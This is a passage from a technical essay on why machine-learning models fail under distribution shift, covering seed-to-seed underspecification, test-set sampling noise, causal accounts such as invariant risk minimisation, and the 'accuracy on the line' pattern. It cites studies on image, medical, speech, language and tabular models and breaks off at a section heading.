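The same thing happens with real data and simple models. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which makes those variants nearly interchangeable as predictors. Researchers therefore group them into clusters and keep one variant from each.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. They trained the scores on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The scores did about equally well on further British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20), so a score's rank in the British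 group explained only about 2% of the variation in its rank in the other group. The usual software's choice of variants was slightly better than a random choice for the British group and no better for the other group.

The same paper gives a theoretical result for a simplified network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Two such networks with different random layers have indistinguishable error on data from the training source. But D'Amour and colleagues could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled the error of one network and hardly affected the other. The result shows that models with indistinguishable error on data from the training source can have different weaknesses. Because the shift was designed to harm one particular network, the result does not show how often such a weakness would cause errors in ordinary deployment.

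### Networks that differ only in their seed

No one can list all the near-optimal models for a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them by retraining. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a new task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. The stress tests used severely corrupted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

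| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably indicate which would do better on pixelated ones. Underspecification predicts this pattern. However, pixelation lowered the copies' accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, and even the best copy probably got about three quarters of the pixelated images wrong. The choice of seed therefore accounts for only a small part of this failure, and the rest was common to all the copies.

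Medical models gave similar results. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, which differed only in their fine-tuning seed, varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Scores vary more on a small test, and the unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues still found a difference after accounting for this (*p* = 0.007). Two of the models predicted risks that matched the actual frequencies of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but not on the fifth. Ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Some variation between skin types looked systematic (*p* = 0.03 for one type), but sampling noise could explain most of it.

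The models varied most in the language experiments. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with five seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times, which made 100 models per task. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. To detect a gender shortcut, the researchers took sentences such as "a doctor is walking" for many professions and measured the gap between each one's similarity to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". They then correlated these gaps with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The models' held-out scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, while their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

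On a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range about as wide, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble each other, so some of the arbitrary variation came from pretraining, before anyone chose the task. In both tasks, held-out accuracy was only weakly related to the gender correlation, so a model could be accurate without relying strongly on the shortcut.

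In a third task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 models scored within about a point of each other on the ordinary test. On nine of twelve stress tests, the rank correlation with ordinary accuracy was below 0.2. The correlation was about 0.4 for spelling errors, so the ordinary score can help rank models for some shifts.

### When every run fails alike

The copies of ResNet-50 mostly failed together on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues would take this as a sign of structural mismatch, but the preference for simple and prominent features could also lead every seed to the same shortcut, even if equally accurate models without it exist. D'Amour and colleagues describe reseeding as a conservative way to explore the near-optimal set.

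Teney and colleagues trained several models at once and penalised them for relying on the same features. The penalty for each pair of models is the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Used alone, it produced models that each depended on a few isolated pixels. They therefore added a second penalty to keep the gradients close to directions in which natural images vary.

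They tried this on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. During training, all four tiles matched the label. A model trained the ordinary way relied only on the digit. Its accuracy was 99.8% when the digit was still informative and about 50%, or chance, when only one of the other tiles was. With eight models and some further refinement, the new method reached 92.3% from house numbers, 80.8% from clothing and 68.5% from vehicles.

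These collages are a less clean case of tied models than they appear, because the network could not use the tiles equally well even though they were equally reliable. A network of the same kind, trained on data in which only the vehicle was informative, reached just 68.6%. A model that used vehicles alone would therefore score far below the digit model on the held-out test.

A second experiment, closer to practice, used slides of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, a task on which other researchers had already seen large differences between seeds. Teney and colleagues kept the features of one trained network fixed and retrained only its final layer. Different seeds then gave almost identical results, with 68.4% accuracy at the test hospitals. With the two penalties, accuracy varied widely between models, and the best model from the full version of the method averaged 82.5%. The researchers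 picked that model using labels from the test hospitals. Accuracy at the training hospitals would not have identified it, because it was uncorrelated with accuracy at the test hospitals.

In the reseeding test, runs that tie on held-out data and then fail differently are evidence of underspecification, but runs that fail alike don't establish a mismatch. In defining underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues count only the models that a pipeline could return, whereas Teney and colleagues count any model of the chosen architecture that fits the training and validation data. Only the second definition includes a better model that ordinary training never finds.

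### How much seed variation is sampling noise

Some of the variation in accuracy between seeds has nothing to do with the quality of the models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some pairs of runs differed by more than a percentage point in accuracy on its 10,000 test images. But when Jordan split the test images into halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage was luck.

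Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image *i*. If a run's error on one image is independent of its errors on the others, the variance of test accuracy across runs is the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) divided by *n*², where *n* is the number of test images. For CIFAR-10 this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. From the excess variance, Jordan estimated that the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.033 points, and 0.034 for a network trained on ImageNet.

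For a task with two classes, Jordan derives an even simpler rule. If real differences between runs are negligible and the runs are jointly well calibrated (of the images that 30% of runs call cows, about 30% are cows), the variance between runs is about the error rate divided by 2*n*. For a cow classifier with 4% error on 2,000 test photographs, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. If an engineer reran the training and kept the run with the highest score, that run's advantage would mostly be due to chance.

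This objection weakens one piece of the evidence for underspecification. In Jordan's ImageNet runs, observed accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but real in-distribution accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.034 points. Even if real in-distribution accuracy exactly determined accuracy on corrupted images, the observed correlation would be only about 0.034/0.118, or 0.29. With 50 models, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero. The weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues report for images therefore don't prove that the two kinds of accuracy are unrelated, but they support the practical claim that the held-out score can't be used to pick the better copy.

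Sampling noise does not explain the spread on corrupted images. Independent errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, because ε(1 − ε) is never more than a quarter. The standard deviation across the copies of ResNet-50 was 2.4 points on pixelated images, so sampling noise accounts for less than 1% of that variance.

Jordan found the same contrast. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the real standard deviation was 0.071 points on a newly collected set meant to match ImageNet, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.257, about one pair in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point on sketches. The differences are real but small for these networks and shifts.

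Jordan also found large real differences between fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large. Even without a shift, the standard deviation on a small paraphrase task was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. D'Amour and colleagues used BERT-Large for their language experiments, so some of the spread they found may reflect this model's instability, although their runs had not visibly gone wrong on held-out data.

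### Speech and language models in 2026

The largest recent gap between the two kinds of spread comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech model on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, using six seeds. Word error rates differed between seeds by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so choosing by held-out score would have selected the worst model for Common Voice. That would happen by chance one time in six, so it is not evidence that models with better held-out scores tend to do worse on other data.

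Two checks answer Jordan's objection. First, the researchers enlarged the test set for accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. This reduced the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings ninefold, but the ratio of the worst accent group's error to the best group's varied almost as much between seeds as before, with its standard deviation falling only from 1.27 to 1.22. Second, because a hard test might make models' error rates differ more even without any distribution shift, they compared the spread on Common Voice with that on difficult audiobooks. The standard deviation was 1.1% of the average error on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

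The seed also affected how errors were distributed across groups. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate in another dataset, error rates differed by up to 4.68 points across the six runs. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect the results only through details such as the order of the examples.

Ginjala and colleagues found that the seed mattered more when the training set grew from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech, but less on most measures when it grew to 960 hours and included more varied speech. For a larger model, with eight billion parameters, results from three seeds spanned 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

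For language models, an arbitrary choice in pretraining can remain hidden until someone fine-tunes the model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities. The models' final losses were all within a 5% band. They then taught each model a new task about angles, using sets of cities from a single group (the Americas or the rest of the world), and tested it on sets that mixed the groups. Accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On unmixed sets, models that failed the mixed test did as well as models that passed it.

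Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. When they trained a poor model to imitate the internal activations of a good one, its accuracy on mixed sets rose to about 0.28. Imitating the good model's outputs had no such effect.

They repeated part of this with Pythia, a family of public language models released with ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in, then tested whether the models could combine two facts that had appeared only separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million.

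A much larger example is less clear. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek. Three runs with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark, a range wider than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe. But the developers could see from the benchmark which run was worse, whereas an underspecified pipeline returns models that look equally good. The low-scoring run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, so part of its loss came from formatting. All three runs almost always reasoned in Greek, a behaviour that the training data did specify.

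Seeds don't always matter much. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared how well language models trained with three different seeds learned grammatical constructions, across more than 3,000 combinations of construction and training set-up. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and gaps tended to be larger for constructions the models learned less well.

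### A forecast of the spread

If this view is right, models with the same held-out score will differ in behaviour that the held-out test does not check. An engineer can measure how much they differ by training the cow classifier ten times and testing every copy on cows on sand. The chance that an eleventh copy scores within the range of the first ten is 9 in 11, or 82%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This forecast applies only to that pipeline and that stress test. Changing the architecture or the learning rate could produce a different range, and so could testing on the farm's own photographs.

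When the spread between seeds is large, a researcher who compares single runs of two models can easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to estimate how much more evidence is needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another once seed variation is counted as a source of error.

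Unlabelled data from deployment can give some warning of a wide spread. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error on ObjectNet had to be at least 25%. It was 74%, because the copies also made many of the same mistakes. Disagreement can therefore badly understate the error rate.

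None of this identifies which copy will fail. The seed doesn't help either, because training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. When Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, the resulting network classified 5.14% of test images differently from the original, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. A copy that does well on one stress test may also do badly on another. Among Jordan's ImageNet networks, accuracy on sketches was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet.

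A small set of labeled examples from the deployment would settle the matter, though an engineer who uses them is measuring the failure rather than forecasting it. In the tissue experiment, Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on 1% of the images from the test hospitals, fewer than 1,000, correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest.

The most direct attempt to pick out the good models before fine-tuning had limited success. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models reached an accuracy of 0.30 or more on mixed sets of cities. The 10% of models with the lowest pretraining loss included two of those 15, about as many as a random 10% would. A simple probe of each model's internal activations did better, and the 10% it ranked highest included seven of the 15.

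## The view that the fault lies in the training data's mismatch with use

Picking the best of several trained copies helps only if one of them learned a suitable rule. Under a structural mismatch, training can succeed completely and still produce a model that fails in use, because the wrong rule scores best on the training data. Bernhard Schölkopf, Jonas Peters, Martin Arjovsky and others who explain failures this way look for the fault in how the data were generated, which they describe in terms of cause and effect.

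### Ink on the skin

Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with violet ink before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed each of 130 lesions with and without ink, and also cropped the images to remove the markings.

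| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 benign moles) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The lesions were the same each time, so the ink very probably caused the 41 extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues conjecture that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. Cropping also gave better results than leaving the skin unmarked, so something else around the lesions, or their size in the frame, must have affected the network too.

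A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The diagrams below show three ways ink could predict melanoma without influencing it.

| Source of the link | Diagram | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | melanoma → photograph kept ← ink | The archive keeps marked lesions mainly when they prove to be melanomas | Patients arrive unselected |
| Confounding | melanoma ← type of clinic → ink | Cancer clinics see more melanomas and mark more skin | A single clinic marks every lesion |
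| Recorded judgment | label ← doctor's suspicion → ink | The doctor who draws the mark also supplies the label | The model sees the lesion before any doctor has judged it |

A correlation of this kind creates a structural mismatch only when the ink adds information that the rest of the photograph lacks. If a lesion's appearance determined the diagnosis, a model that ignored the ink could be just as accurate on the training data, and a failure would depend on which model the training happened to find. But doctors also feel lesions, for example, and *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* points out that touch matters when they estimate a melanoma's thickness before surgery. If what doctors feel affects which lesions they mark, the ink adds such information, and the most accurate model for the training data has to use it.

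The researchers in that study kept photographs with ink in their own dataset. Every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, and the task was to tell invasive melanomas from those that had not yet spread deeper. They thought the ink was less of a problem for this task, because a mark that helps distinguish melanomas from moles does not necessarily help distinguish one melanoma from another. But they saw a risk that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often.

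### Input shifts and relationship shifts

A dataset with inputs *X* and labels *Y* has two parts: P(*X*), how often each input occurs, and P(*Y*|*X*), how probable each label is for a given input. An input shift, usually called covariate shift, changes only P(*X*). A relationship shift, often called concept shift, changes P(*Y*|*X*).

Cows on a beach are an example of input shift, because a cow on sand is unusual but still a cow, so one rule could be right on both the pasture and the beach. Under a relationship shift, the same input calls for a different answer or a different degree of confidence. If one clinic marks only suspicious lesions and another marks all of them, identical photographs of marked lesions can have different probabilities of melanoma, and no single rule based only on the photograph gives the right probability at both clinics.

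Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that the direction of cause and effect indicates which part of the data distribution will stay stable. If *X* causes *Y*, then P(*Y*|*X*) describes a mechanism, and there is no reason to expect it to change when its inputs become more or less common. They add a caution that applies to the cow example: a model trained on limited data may fit common inputs well and rare ones badly, so it can still fail when the inputs shift.

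If *Y* causes *X*, P(*X*|*Y*) is the stable part. Suppose that an irregular border appears on 90% of melanomas and 10% of moles everywhere. In a clinic where half the lesions are melanomas, 90% of lesions with such a border are melanomas. In a screening programme where 5% of lesions are melanomas, the figure is 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 32%. The right prediction differs even though the disease produces the same signs in both places. Schölkopf observed in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that many classifiers predict causes from effects in this way.

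An unexpected implication of this account is that extra unlabeled inputs should not help a model learn when *X* causes *Y*, because P(*X*) then contains no information about P(*Y*|*X*), but they might help when *Y* causes *X*. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in the published results of three other studies.

Researchers can disagree about whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Schölkopf and colleagues hold that in handwriting the label causes the image, since a person intends to write a 7 and then writes one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which a fictional student argues that the image causes the label, because an annotator wrote the label after looking at the image. The student concludes that P(*Y*|*X*) should be stable wherever annotators agree. A second student replies that some labels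 do not come from looking at the image, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray. On this argument, a dermatologist's reading of a photograph alone would be a more stable target than a biopsy result, even though the biopsy is better evidence of cancer.

### Learning from several environments

Arjovsky and colleagues propose to find stable relationships by comparing datasets from different places or times, which they call environments. Engineers usually shuffle such data together, which destroys the evidence of which relationships vary between environments. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

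Their simplest example has a cause *X*₁ with variance σ², a label *Y* equal to *X*₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect *X*₂ equal to *Y* plus noise of variance 1. The table gives the best linear rule for each choice of inputs when σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

| Inputs | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
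| *X*₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on the cause alone has the same weight in both environments. Its error is also more than ten times that of the rule using both inputs, so ordinary training would never produce it. It is the better rule only when something breaks the link between the label and its effect, such as an instrument that records *X*₂ wrongly.

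Peters and two co-authors had earlier developed a method that searches for a set of inputs whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. The method needs meaningful variables to choose from, which single pixels are not. Invariant risk minimisation instead learns features from the raw input and requires one classifier built on those features to be the best possible in every environment.

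The exact problem is hard to solve, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary error. If multiplying all the model's outputs by a number *w* slightly different from 1 would lower the error in some environment, the model is not optimal there. The penalty is the squared slope of the error with respect to *w* at *w* = 1, summed over the environments.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on the tinted digits of Colored-MNIST, which they built in three steps:

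1. They gave each handwritten digit a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9.
2. They flipped a random quarter of these labels to get the final ones, so the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment.
3. They coloured each image red or green, so that colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

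If the two training environments are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images. Its errors are independent of the errors made when predicting from the digit.

| | Digit right | Digit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour right | 63.75% | 21.25% | 85% |
| Colour wrong | 11.25% | 3.75% | 15% |

Colour and digit disagree on 32.5% of the images, and colour is right on 65% of those (21.25% of all images). The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour and ignores the digit. This is also true within each training environment, where colour is right at least 80% of the time, so a held-out test set drawn from either environment would favour colour too.

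| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The penalty works here because colour is not equally reliable in the two training environments. A model that follows colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, so its predictions would improve if its outputs were scaled down in the first and up in the second. A model that follows the digit with 75% confidence is calibrated in both and incurs no penalty.

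The label noise makes this a structural mismatch. Without it, the digit would always predict the label correctly, and the intended rule would be the most accurate one for the training data. A network might still rely on colour because it is easier to learn, but that would be a shortcut in data that also support the intended rule. The dialogue includes a related concession that ordinary training can find a stable rule if some rule makes no errors in any environment and the data come from many environments. The experiment proves that a mismatch can make ordinary training fail, but its designers built the mismatch in, so the result does not show how common mismatches are.

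The method also needs training environments in which the unreliable feature's relationship to the label varies. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, colour would have looked stable. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability across enough varied training environments guarantees stability in other environments, but the number needed grows with the number of dimensions, and they could not prove an equivalent result for nonlinear models. Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can fail on variants of the coloured digits, including some in which colour is the stable feature. On benchmarks of natural shifts, ordinary training often does as well as such methods.

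Other versions of the digits change the causal diagram. In one from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), colour depends on whether the random flip reversed the label. If the classes were equal in size, colour alone would not predict the label, but a model could use it to decide when to reverse the label it predicts from the digit. An engineer who checked only whether colour correlates with the label would miss this use of colour.

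### Which kind of shift is more common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, looked for relationship shifts in tabular data about people and traffic. They trained models on data from one place or period, tested them on data from another, and divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the relationship. Relationship shifts were the main cause of the loss in at least 80% of 169 pairs of training and test settings.

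In one pair, models trained on data from California used nine features to predict whether people in Puerto Rico earned at least $50,000 a year. The relationship between these features and income differed most between the two places for college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was responsible, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The same feature made no significant difference when models trained on data from California were applied to South Dakota.

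This example shows that whether a relationship shift appears depends on which features the table records. People with the same nine features had different chances of a high income in the two places, but the chances were much closer for people who also matched in their English. A photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, while a table with nine columns leaves out a lot, so relationship shifts should be more common in tables than in images.

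Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, reached the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs of American states and territories. The study is much larger but not independent, because it shares two authors and its three census datasets with the earlier one. To test a remedy, the researchers used a language model to turn each row into numerical features, trained a small network on them, and then trained it further on 32 labelled examples from the new state. This raised performance in predicting public health insurance by an average of 1.2 percentage points across all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points across the 500 worst.

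*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) gives weaker support. Both a standard tree-based method and a pretrained network for tables were more accurate on datasets with input shifts than on datasets with relationship shifts. However, the difference may partly reflect how hard the datasets are, and some of them came from Liu and colleagues. Even in Liu and colleagues' own data, relationship shifts do not always dominate. When models for public insurance in New York were moved from 2010 data to 2017 data, input shifts accounted for more of the loss.

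### Hidden confounding

One argument for using only the causes of the label in a model is that causal relationships are stable. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states a theorem that a predictor based on the causal features is the best possible in every environment, provided the label depends on those features in the same way everywhere. The Puerto Rico result shows how this assumption can fail when the table omits one of the causes.

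There is also direct evidence against the advice. Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 tabular tasks and found that those using every available feature did better than those using only causal ones, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute this to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the label. In predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policy might affect both household income and who gets the benefit. Writing *U* for the hidden variable, the diagram determines what changes along with it:

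- *U* → *Y* → *X*: the labels become more or less common, but P(*X*|*Y*) stays the same.
- *U* → *X* → *Y*: the inputs change, but P(*Y*|*X*) stays the same.
- *U* → *X* and *U* → *Y*: both P(*X*|*Y*) and P(*Y*|*X*) can change at once.

In the last case, a feature that causes nothing can help if it indicates the value of *U*. Suppose that *U* has mean 0 and variance 1 at the training site. The recorded cause is *X* = *U* + noise of variance 1, the label is *Y* = *X* + *U*, and a proxy is *S* = *U* + noise of variance ¼. At a new site, the mean of *U* is 2. The table gives the mean squared error of the best linear rule from the training site.

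| Inputs | Training site | New site | New site, where *S* also reads 3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| *X* and *S* | 0.17 | 0.28 | 5.61 |

The proxy reduces the error at the new site by four fifths as long as it still tracks *U*. If a change in the survey makes the proxy read too low, the model that uses it does much worse than the one that uses the cause alone. Surgical ink could be such a proxy. It may indicate what a doctor found by examining the patient, but it would stop doing so if a clinic started marking every lesion.

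Reddy and colleagues' measurements only partly support their explanation. The table shows average out-of-distribution accuracy for three of the methods they tested, with increasingly broad sets of features.

| Method | Causal | Also arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a tree-based method | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |

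For XGBoost and the ordinary neural network, nearly all of the gain came from features that might well be causes. Adding clearly non-causal features raised XGBoost's score by 0.28 points and lowered the neural network's by about half a point. The strictly causal feature sets may have done badly mostly because they left out real causes.

Reddy and colleagues also report relationship shifts in all eight of their datasets, but their estimates can't be right as they stand, because seven are close to 2 on a measure that can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Their theoretical case for learning a separate relationship in each environment also has a gap, because it equates the information that features carry about the label in pooled data with the information they carry within each environment. If everyone in one state is poor and receives food stamps, and everyone in another is rich and does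 not, income predicts whether someone receives food stamps perfectly in the pooled data but not at all within either state. The argument about proxies does not depend on this theorem.

### Forecasts from a known difference between sites

An engineer can forecast a failure from a causal diagram by finding the arrow that differs between the training site and the new one, following it to the features the model uses, and working out whether they still carry the same information about the label. For the skin network, the forecast is many more false alarms but few missed melanomas at a clinic that marks every lesion with ink before photographing it. The experiment by Winkler and colleagues suggests that, if the clinic's moles resemble the ones they tested, the network will raise a false alarm on about 54% of them, compared with 16% without ink. The engineer can find out whether this forecast applies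 by asking the clinic how it uses ink.

This works only if the diagram contains the arrow that matters. Liu and colleagues thought of language after they used labels from Puerto Rico to find the people for whom the models went wrong. An engineer in California who drew a diagram of the nine recorded features, with a stable arrow from each to income, would have predicted no relationship shift and would not have expected the loss of about ten points.

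## The view that ordinary test accuracy already predicts performance elsewhere

Under the accounts so far, forecasting a model's accuracy on data from elsewhere requires knowing which features a network learns most easily, how much repeated training runs differ, or which arrow in a causal diagram changes between sites. The engineer already has the held-out score. If accuracy elsewhere depended only on that score, the engineer could pick the model with the best score and forecast its accuracy without knowing why models fail.

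### A single line for very different models

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy often predicts performance elsewhere fairly well. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data and on data from another source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

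The line is straight only after a rescaling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a point gained at 98% removes half of the remaining errors, while a point gained at 60% removes one in forty. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, allows for this by stretching the ends of the scale. It replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then:

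Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + offset

Suppose one older cow classifier scored 84.1% on held-out photographs and 69.1% at the coastal farm, and another scored 93.3% and 84.1%. On the rescaled axes, the first went from 1 to 0.5 and the second from 1.5 to 1, so the line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5. A new classifier with a held-out accuracy of 97.7% is at 2 on the rescaled axis. We can forecast from these scores alone, without any information about grass or sand, that it should be at 1.5 at the farm, which is an accuracy of 93.3%.

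The table lists some of the fits Miller and colleagues found. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training source | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | New photographs collected to match | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected to match | 0.996 | 219 |
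| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

R² was above 0.98 for seven of the ten pairs of datasets in their summary. But the summary includes only pairs where they saw a clear trend, so seven in ten is not an estimate of how often shifts in general produce such a close fit.

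Networks moved along the line but not away from it when their size, regularisation or optimiser was changed, when training was stopped early, or when they were trained on random samples as small as 1% of CIFAR-10. Earlier theory only bounded the difference between the two accuracies by a measure of distance between the datasets, which leaves a wide range of possible results unless the datasets are nearly the same.

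The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy on shifted data, but the line does not explain why. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10's classes, without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lost less accuracy between the original CIFAR-10 test set and the newly collected one than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from fitting the training source too closely. The new photographs are probably harder as well, since the ImageNet networks still lost some accuracy.

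### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory, in which the inputs for each class form a cloud around a centre, at +*μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other, with spread σ in each of *d* directions. A linear classifier whose weights *θ* have length 1 then has a rescaled accuracy of *θ*·*μ*/σ. At the new site the centre moves to α*μ* + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. The rescaled accuracy there is:

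(α/γ) × (*θ*·*μ*/σ) + β(*θ*·Δ)/(γσ)

The first term gives a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how much the classifier's weights overlap with the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, with a typical overlap of about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. So every classifier falls close to the line.

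This argument fails if the shift is not random with respect to what the models learned, for example if it reverses a shortcut they rely on. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knew the models could choose Δ to break the line. Moving cows from grass to sand can break it without an adversary, because that shift is along the background direction, to which ordinarily trained models give heavy weight. Classifiers that rely on the background to different degrees would then deviate from the line by different amounts.

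### Ordinary training against methods built for shifts

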